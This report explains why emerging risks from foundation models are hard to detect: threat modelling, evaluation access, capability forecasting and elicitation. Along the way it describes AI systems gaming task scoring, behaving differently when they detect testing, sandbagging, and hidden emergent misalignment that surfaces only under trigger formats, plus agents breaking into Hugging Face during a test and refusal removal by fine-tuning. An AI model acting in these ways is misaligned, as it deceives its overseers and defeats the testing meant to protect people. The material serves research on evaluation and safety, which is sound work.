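# Obstacles to identifying emerging risks from foundation models

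## How new risks in foundation models are looked for

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can draft a letter, write software or answer a question about a medical record. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), choosing the word "foundation" because the model is an unfinished base on which others build. Other writers call roughly the same systems "general-purpose AI", or "frontier AI" when they mean the most capable ones.

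An emerging risk is a possible harm from a foundation model that is either new in kind or known but newly within the model's capabilities. For example, biological weapons are an old danger, but a model that could guide an untrained person through making one would open a new route to it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written for governments with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out such help through testing.

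A capability is something a model can do under favourable conditions, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. A propensity is something a model tends to do when nothing forces it either way. The distinction matters because a model with no bad propensity can still do damage if a user intends harm. The AI security company Gray Swan recently measured one propensity, "reward hacking", in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

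An evaluation, such as Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, is a structured test of a model's capabilities, its propensities or the safeguards around it. Testers decide what to test from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a model could lead to a particular harm. A threat model for a cyberattack might run from finding a flaw, to exploiting it, to moving through the victim's network without setting off alarms, and an evaluation might cover just one of those steps. Testers run the evaluation on a checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its training. A developer saves many checkpoints, and a result for one from March may not hold for the version released in May after further training. Developers usually publish a system card with the release, which reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It might include how often the model refused when experts tried to get weapons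 instructions from it.

### Where the worry came from

A foundation model picks up its abilities in training rather than from instructions written by programmers, so its developers find out afterwards what those abilities are. Bommasani and colleagues called this emergence. Their main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor. Users could get GPT-3 to take on a new task by describing it in a prompt, which nobody had trained the model to do or expected it to do. Bommasani and colleagues also described a second trend, homogenization, in which a few models underlie many products, so a flaw in one model passes into everything built on it.

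Steinhardt, in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, replied that they had not taken their own argument far enough. He used "emergence" to mean a change in kind that results from a change in amount, as when rising temperature melts ice. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic appeared over a 30-fold increase in model size. If harmless abilities could appear that way, so could hacking or deception. He estimated that a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from first signs to ubiquity, while institutions often need years or decades to respond. This was an extrapolation from a handful of cases, and he granted that the machine learning of the day looked far removed from automated cyberattacks. Such attacks have looked less far-fetched since July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

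Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes proposed a way to catch new risks early in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines extreme harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It recommends that developers test whether a model has the capabilities to cause such harm and, separately, whether it has the propensity to do so. Developers should test smaller models before a big training run, repeat the tests at intervals during the run, and be ready to delay or pause it. As a cautious rule of thumb, they should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued goals its developer didn't intend.

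Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged several limits of testing. How much harm a model does depends on the world around it, including tools that do not exist yet. Nobody can list every way a model could lead to disaster. Capabilities can also go unnoticed. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step made it perform significantly better. A model that understands its situation might behave well because it is being tested. Some abilities appear only in models larger than those used in early trials. Too few outside organizations were able to do the testing, and people might trust a clean result too much and release a risky model because of it. At least one of these problems has grown since. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous capability.

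### How the search runs today

Much of the 2023 plan has become routine at the largest developers. The search begins with threat modelling. A developer's safety staff, often with specialists in fields such as biology or network security, write down how the model could contribute to a harm and choose which steps to test. Older industries have methods for this, such as fishbone analysis, where a team starts from an accident and works back to its possible causes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers designed most of these methods for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, which a model with countless uses lacks.

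Companies mostly keep the details of their threat models private. The public sees a list of dangers in the developer's safety framework, the document that sets out which capabilities would trigger which precautions. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Ziosi and colleagues find less systematic attention to the circumstances of use, such as which tools and permissions someone gives the model. This gap matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has a company's passwords.

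Testing starts while the model is still in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which models run in sealed-off computing environments without live internet access; internal deployment, in which employees use the model for their own work; and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Besides running automated tests, developers use red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Few people outside the company see the raw results. Developers have good reason to do this work in-house, because their staff know the model's design and can reach parts of it that outsiders cannot. Shevlane and colleagues held that nothing could replace in-house testing.

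Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that developers still do much of the testing of their own models. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that tests built on single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

A developer may also give access to external evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute. External evaluators are not always fully independent of the developer. In many early audits, according to the studies that Ziosi and colleagues reviewed, the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto publication of a bad result. These arrangements are changing. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators,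 and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key companies have committed to opening their operations to them. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps control of the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

The developer decides whether to release a model. Staff compare the test results with thresholds that the company set in advance, usually as if-then commitments: if the model can meaningfully help a novice make a weapon, then stricter security and monitoring must be in place. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review the judgement, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. The process can delay a release, as it did when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needed more time to meet its own standards.

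But the thresholds concern capability, which is only a proxy for risk. In US aviation, by contrast, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers' frameworks typically contain no such figure, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Outsiders learn the reasons for that decision from the system card, if the developer includes them.

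After a model is released, developers use automated systems to look for misuse by customers and unsafe actions by the model. OpenAI now also applies these systems to all internal uses that involve tools. Companies that build products on the model can see how their own customers use it. Researchers and governments see little of this information, apart from the anonymised usage statistics that some developers publish.

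If something still goes wrong, the last way to identify the risk is through an incident report. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor cover cases from around the world, but they depend heavily on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that the entries may be the most publicised events rather than the most likely or most severe. A Californian law, SB 53, now sets incident-reporting requirements for developers, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers serious incidents. A good report restarts the search for risks by giving threat modellers a case they had not imagined.

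### The chain of detection

For a dangerous behaviour to become known in time, someone has to think of looking for it, have the access to test for it, draw it out of the model, read the result correctly, and report it to people who can still act. Suppose these succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. The figures are invented, and none of them looks alarming. If each is the chance that a step succeeds once the steps before it have succeeded, the chance that the whole chain holds is their product:

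0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.32

The behaviour therefore stays hidden or comes out too late two times in three. Improving a single step has a limited effect. If the weakest step, drawing the behaviour out, improved from 0.7 to 0.9, the overall probability of detecting the behaviour in time would rise to about 0.41.

A clean result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model without the problem gives the same result as one whose problem was lost at any of the five links. Suppose there was a 20% chance before testing that the model had the dangerous behaviour, and that there are no false alarms. If a search that would reveal the behaviour 32% of the time finds nothing, the chance is still about 14.5%.

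Bengio and colleagues sort ten challenges for managing AI risk into four groups, and these groups weaken different links in the chain.

The first group of obstacles consists of gaps in scientific understanding. Training objectives capture only part of what developers want, researchers cannot yet reliably explain a model's outputs, and performance in tests is a poor guide to behaviour in the real world. These gaps make it hard to know what to look for, to elicit the relevant behaviour and to interpret the results.

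Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, which affects both access and reporting. They know what data they used and what problems arose in training, and they have internal models more capable than any the public can use. Outsiders cannot easily build their own copies to study, because the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027 at that rate.

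Market failures can discourage companies from looking for risks, shorten the time for testing and make companies less open about what they find. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Much of the harm from a missed risk would fall on third parties, and it is unclear who would be liable.

Problems of institutional design and coordination do most of their damage at the end. Major laws take years while models change by the month, the same few models serve many sectors at once, and a harm may occur in a different country from the one where the developer sits. A finding can be correct and prompt and still reach nobody with the power to act on it. (The fit is loose. The four groups describe the management of AI risk in general, and unclear liability, for one, affects the discovery of risks only through its effect on incentives.)

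Because one cause can strain several links together, the links are not independent, and averages taken separately for each link can mislead when someone multiplies them. Imagine that half of all risks are familiar, with established threat models and practised testers, and half are unfamiliar. These figures are invented as well:

| Link | Average | Familiar risk | Unfamiliar risk |
|---|---|---|---|
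| Someone thinks to look | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Has the access | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Draws the behaviour out | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reads it correctly | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Reports it in time | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Product of the column | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.14 |

The averages are the same as in the first example, but the true detection rate across both kinds of risk is now about 0.40, the mean of 0.66 and 0.14. The simple product therefore underestimated detection overall and greatly overestimated it for unfamiliar risks, which are the ones a search for emerging risks is meant to find. A deadline can create the same dependence, because a fixed launch date leaves less time for outsiders to get access, for testers to try harder methods and for anyone to investigate an odd result.

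Extra testers add less when they work in the same way as the existing ones. If two teams each caught 32% of dangerous behaviours and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch about 54%. But teams that share the same threat models, tools and restricted access will tend to miss the same behaviours. In the worst case, the second team finds nothing new and the total stays at 32%.

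## Predicting capabilities and harms before there is anything to test

People can only test for a dangerous behaviour if someone has thought to look for it, and much of that thinking happens before the model exists. At that stage, developers and governments have to forecast how well the next model will do on tasks that people already measure (such as coding problems), which abilities it will gain that nobody measures, and what people will do with those abilities.

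Predictions about foundation models are uncertain in different ways. An insurer faces ordinary risk. It cannot know which houses will burn down this year, but it knows what a fire is and has long records of how often fires happen. Under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on a list of possible outcomes. Predicting a model's scores on known tasks is fairly close to the insurer's situation, because past scores exist and the scale is fixed. Predicting unmeasured abilities is much further from it, because nobody can assign a probability to an outcome they haven't listed. Predicting what people will do with a model is also difficult because criminals, customers and defenders react to one another's choices.

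### Why loss is easier to predict than abilities

The best forecasts in AI are of training loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the loss measures how bad its predictions are on average. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and about 0.11 if it was 90%.

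Loss falls smoothly as developers use bigger models and more data. The trend spans more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The usual formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Developers train a series of small models, fit the constants to the results, and calculate the loss of a large model before training it.

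Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the formula holds even for models with 4 million parameters, but only if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. They saw no pattern when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but got an accurate law with 256. Even then, small errors grew as they extrapolated from it.

A developer can learn little about a particular ability from even a precise forecast of loss, because loss is an average over a huge amount of text, most of which doesn't depend on that ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires the model to multiply. If the model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 10% to giving them 90%, it has more or less learned to multiply, yet its average loss falls by only about 0.0002. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, also say that averaging hides the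 signal, and add that no simple family of curves fits every task, since performance improves steadily on some tasks as models grow, levels off on others and gets worse on some.

### The dispute over sudden emergence

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then scored well above chance. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the reason. Google's PaLM, with about three times as many parameters, later beat chance without a significant change in design,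 so a forecast based on GPT-3's result or its developers' explanation would have been wrong.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that such jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Imagine a task in which a model must get 50 steps right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer succeeds with probability p^50:

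| Chance of getting each step right | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

When a model's accuracy per step on a 50-step task rises from 90% to 99%, the average number of mistakes falls from five to a half, which looks like ordinary progress, but the share of perfect answers rises from 0.5% to about 60%. A researcher who counts only perfect answers sees an ability appear suddenly. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that succeeds in 0.5% of tries has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

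Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models. They kept the models' answers to arithmetic problems but counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, and the jump became a gradual improvement. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also produced "emergent" abilities in small image models by choosing a strict enough rule.

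This shows that a jump in a score is not, by itself, evidence of a jump inside the model, but it doesn't make dangerous abilities easy to foresee. All-or-nothing scoring is the right choice for many dangerous tasks, because an intrusion that fails at step 38 of 50 may leave the attacker with nothing. Small errors in forecasting per-step accuracy also compound over many steps. Someone who expects a model to get 97% of steps right, when it will get 99%, predicts a 22% success rate on a 50-step task that the model will complete 60% of the time.

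The steps may not be independent either, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose 49 of a task's 50 steps are easy, but no current model can do the other one. Models would then get 98% of the steps right but always fail the task, until a new model could do the remaining step.

Schaeffer and colleagues made some jumps in performance disappear by using the Brier score, which measures the gap between a model's stated probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve without any gain in ability. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

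Schaeffer said that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable capabilities, according to Stanford HAI, his university's institute for human-centred AI. He and his colleagues claimed less in their paper, saying that language models might still have emergent abilities and that they were challenging the earlier evidence. Wei and colleagues had already seen loss improve on six tasks while the models' scores stayed near chance, but this did not help them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

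### What researchers can predict now

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, performance was noisy, stayed flat, got worse, rose and fell, or jumped. Results also depended on details of the set-up. Performance on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's, although the two groups shared several training texts and tasks.

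Later results are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports, based on 130 experiments, that accuracy on 12 popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in the training budget, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on the records of openly available models and used it to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve.

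Ordinary benchmark scores seem to be getting more predictable, at least for models like the ones in these experiments. But the largest model in the power-law study had 17 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as GPT-3. A low average error can also hide a large error on the task that matters. And both methods predict scores on a test, so neither can be used for an ability that has no test yet.

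### Why a forecast expires

People keep changing what a model can do after its initial training. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from this later work, such as refining a model for specific tasks or letting it use more computing power to produce intermediate steps before it answers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews studies that found large differences between models trained with similar amounts of computing power, because later training had brought out different abilities. Knowing exactly how much computing power will be used to train the next model would still leave a wide range of possible results.

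A model's success rate on the 50-step task can rise sharply after release. Suppose a developer releases a model that gets each step right 90% of the time and correctly reports that it completes the task in 0.5% of tries. Six months later, without retraining the model, someone connects it to a tool that catches and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes. The model now gets each step right 99% of the time and completes the task in about 60% of tries.

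Someone with a bigger computing budget could get a similar result by brute force. If the tries are independent and a successful one is easy to recognise, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries is:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

Scaffolding is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A forecast made at release assumes the scaffolding and budgets of that time, so it can become wrong when those change, even if the model's weights do not.

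### How forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 that included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

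The forecast was less wrong than it looks. GPT-5.2 was scored on problems from the third quarter of 2025, and models may score lower on later sets. According to a comment under the post, the set had only 15 problems, so the score of 33% meant five solved problems and the forecast of 14% meant about two. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 increased the number solved by at least one model by two.

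Still, the Forecasting Research Institute found in earlier work that specialists and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. In the spring of 2026, it asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a human would take to do software tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The longest was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

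Forecasts about biology have also lagged behind model capabilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The forecasters expected such capabilities to take until 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, some arrived within months of the survey, and OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists.

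Researchers can check the virology forecast by giving a model the test, but they have no similar way to check the epidemic forecast. If the yearly risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

A randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in 2025 offers a partial check on such forecasts. It measured how much language models help people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than biosecurity or virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

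### What nobody put on the list

These forecasts covered only questions that someone had thought to ask. Threat lists have the same limit, as a 2025 experiment showed. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and talked of taking over the world in conversations unrelated to code. None of this was in the training examples, and a copy trained on secure code did not behave this way. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

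How often the behavior appeared depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the rate was 20% on eight questions the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Someone writing a threat model for a coding assistant would worry about flawed code but would have no obvious reason to ask the assistant about Nazis.

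Once researchers knew about the effect, they found it with many kinds of training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports it in models trained on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of a model's answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned after training on medical examples, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the questions and scoring differ.

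Some evidence also suggests that the danger is easy to overstate. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, they could avoid it by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the task. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment with about 200 harmless examples.

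However, a remedy can hide the problem without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt told it to format its answer like Python code. A developer that knew to test for emergent misalignment could therefore still miss it by using the usual test.

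Lists of forbidden content have a similar weakness. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers. One of their filters removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

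A surprising model behavior can become partly predictable after someone has found it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They knew what to predict because Betley and colleagues had already discovered emergent misalignment by accident.

### The evidence dilemma

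Governments and companies have to decide how to respond to these risks with limited evidence, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Capabilities improve quickly, but evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

When the probability of a harm is known, decision-makers can calculate whether a precaution is worth its cost. A precaution that costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $50 billion harm is worth buying if the harm has more than a 2% chance of happening. But if informed people's estimates range from 0.5% to 10%, the calculation can support either decision, and if nobody has imagined the harm, nobody can do the calculation.

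People who favour acting early can point to the record of expert forecasts. If experts tend to expect capabilities later than they arrive, a government that plans to act when a danger is close may not act until the danger has arrived. The capability could then spread before the government passes a law. And for some harms, such as an epidemic, conclusive evidence would come only from the disaster itself, which a government cannot undo the way it can repeal an unnecessary rule.

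Those who would rather wait reply that early evidence often looks different later. The laboratory trial lowered most forecasts of an outbreak, and emergent misalignment was inconsistent or absent in most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. A rule based on a mistaken threat model can lead scarce testers to look for the wrong danger, and it becomes hard to remove once companies and regulators have organised their work around it. Delay also has drawbacks, because people already use these models in healthcare and scientific research. It is also unclear how much capability to prepare for. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

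The argument for waiting is stronger when a harm would build up gradually and people could reverse it, and weaker when the first incident could kill thousands. Waiting also helps only if someone is gathering evidence in the meantime. If nobody runs the tests, a government that waits a year will face a more capable model with the same weak evidence.

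## Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation means getting a model to do a task as well as it can, by choosing its prompt, tools and computing budget or by training it further. A score shows how well the model did with one tester's choices. A model that solves 30% of the tasks in a sound test can solve at least that many, and someone else might get 60% with a better prompt or a bigger computing budget.

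One success proves that a model has a capability, but a failure has many possible explanations. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to the prompts that testers used, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would bring out good answers. In a translation test, a prompt that included a French–English dictionary would not be reasonable, because it would supply the ability. To show that a model lacks a capability, testers would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and they can't try them all.

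In its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a test set-up unless it describes the elicitation. It cites work by METR on agentic tasks, where changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

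### Prompts and repeated attempts

The easiest way to improve a score is to change the prompt. A tester can include a few solved examples, which is known as few-shot prompting, or write the first words of the model's answer, which is known as prefilling. The gains can be large but are hard to predict. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed several models to answer badly and then tried to recover the correct answers. Five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from about 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from about 24% to 16%.

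Testers can also give the model more than one try at a task. If a model solves a task in 5% of single tries and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A tester who runs the task once will therefore probably record a failure on a task that an attacker could probably complete within 20 tries.

The calculation fails when repeated tries fail for the same reason. Suppose a model scores 5% on a test of 100 tasks because it always solves five of them and never solves the other 95. With 20 tries at each task, it will still solve only five. If it instead has a 10% chance of solving each of 50 tasks on any try and no chance of solving the rest, it will solve about 44 with 20 tries at each.

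A model may also keep giving the same wrong answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers in a run, but ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. Repeated submissions still improved performance on every benchmark where the researchers studied their effect. Separate attempts helped most with question-answering and least with tasks where the model works in a persistent computing environment, presumably because a single long attempt at such a task can build on its own earlier work.

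Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the successful one. Success is easy to recognise when the task is to break into a computer, but harder when it is to plan an experiment. When no one can pick out the right answer, evaluators can instead have the model answer many times and take its most common answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this at OpenAI on two biology tests and found no improvement. The method fails if the model gives the right answer 5% of the time but gives some wrong answer more often.

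### Tools, scaffolding and computing budgets

Researchers find it hard to isolate how much scaffolding adds, because its value depends on the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, notes that a deliberately minimal scaffold called Mini-SWE-Agent reportedly scored about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The paper hypothesizes that more elaborate scaffolds bring diminishing gains. If so, a tester using a simple scaffold may miss little of a model's ability to fix ordinary bugs, but may miss more of its ability to carry out a long cyberattack.

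The effect of the computing budget is much better measured. A model uses tokens as it reasons, calls tools and checks its work, and testers usually stop it at a fixed number. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) varied that limit and found that raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. For about 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks, models succeeded only when they had at least 10 million tokens.

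A fixed token budget mainly hides success on long tasks, because the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that none of them could complete the attack.

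The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. On AISI's cyber tasks, the 80% time horizon of the best models was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Someone who forecasts from low-budget scores will therefore underestimate both current capabilities and the rate of progress.

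Large budgets are expensive, though. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on cyber tasks by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens costs 20 times as much but is only a little over four doublings. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau within the budgets it tried, so even the most expensive runs gave only a lower bound on what the models can do. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* describes a similar experience with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks, where the team expected the gains from extra attempts to level off quickly, but they continued.

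Extra tokens don't improve performance on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that more compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

Using more computing power to answer questions can also partly make up for using less in training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares two models' results on a set of difficult science questions. The smaller one, trained with a tenth as much computing power, matched the larger one's score when it used 1.6 million tokens instead of about 111,000. Beyond some point, however, the smaller model gains nothing from more tokens.

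### Removing refusals and fine-tuning

A model that refuses every dangerous question will score zero on a test of dangerous knowledge, whatever it knows. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further. The release version scored zero on Gryphon Free Response, a biology test with long written answers, because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues trained a copy by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. After further training in biology, the copy scored higher than human experts on the same test.

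Refusals can also lower a score without the tester noticing. In *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI describes reviewing 6,390 records of test runs and finding refusals and faulty tool use among the problems. Someone who looked only at the final scores would have counted these as failures of ability.

Fine-tuning can improve the ability itself. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. They gave it a web browser and specialist biology material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted. They compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High risk level. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It still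 did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

Such a result doesn't show whether the training drew out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. With an open-weight model, the difference hardly matters for the release decision, because attackers can do the training too. It matters more for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where attackers may be able to change only the prompt.

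### Grading the methods on known abilities

Testers don't normally know what score perfect elicitation would produce, so they can't tell how close they have come. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password and compared the results with the models' scores with the password.

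Fine-tuning on good examples usually recovered the hidden performance. When a task required a long answer, such as a computer program, a single example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When a weaker model wrote the examples, performance stayed well below the unlocked level, however many examples the researchers used. They pointed out that this weakened the conclusions of a 2024 test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude.

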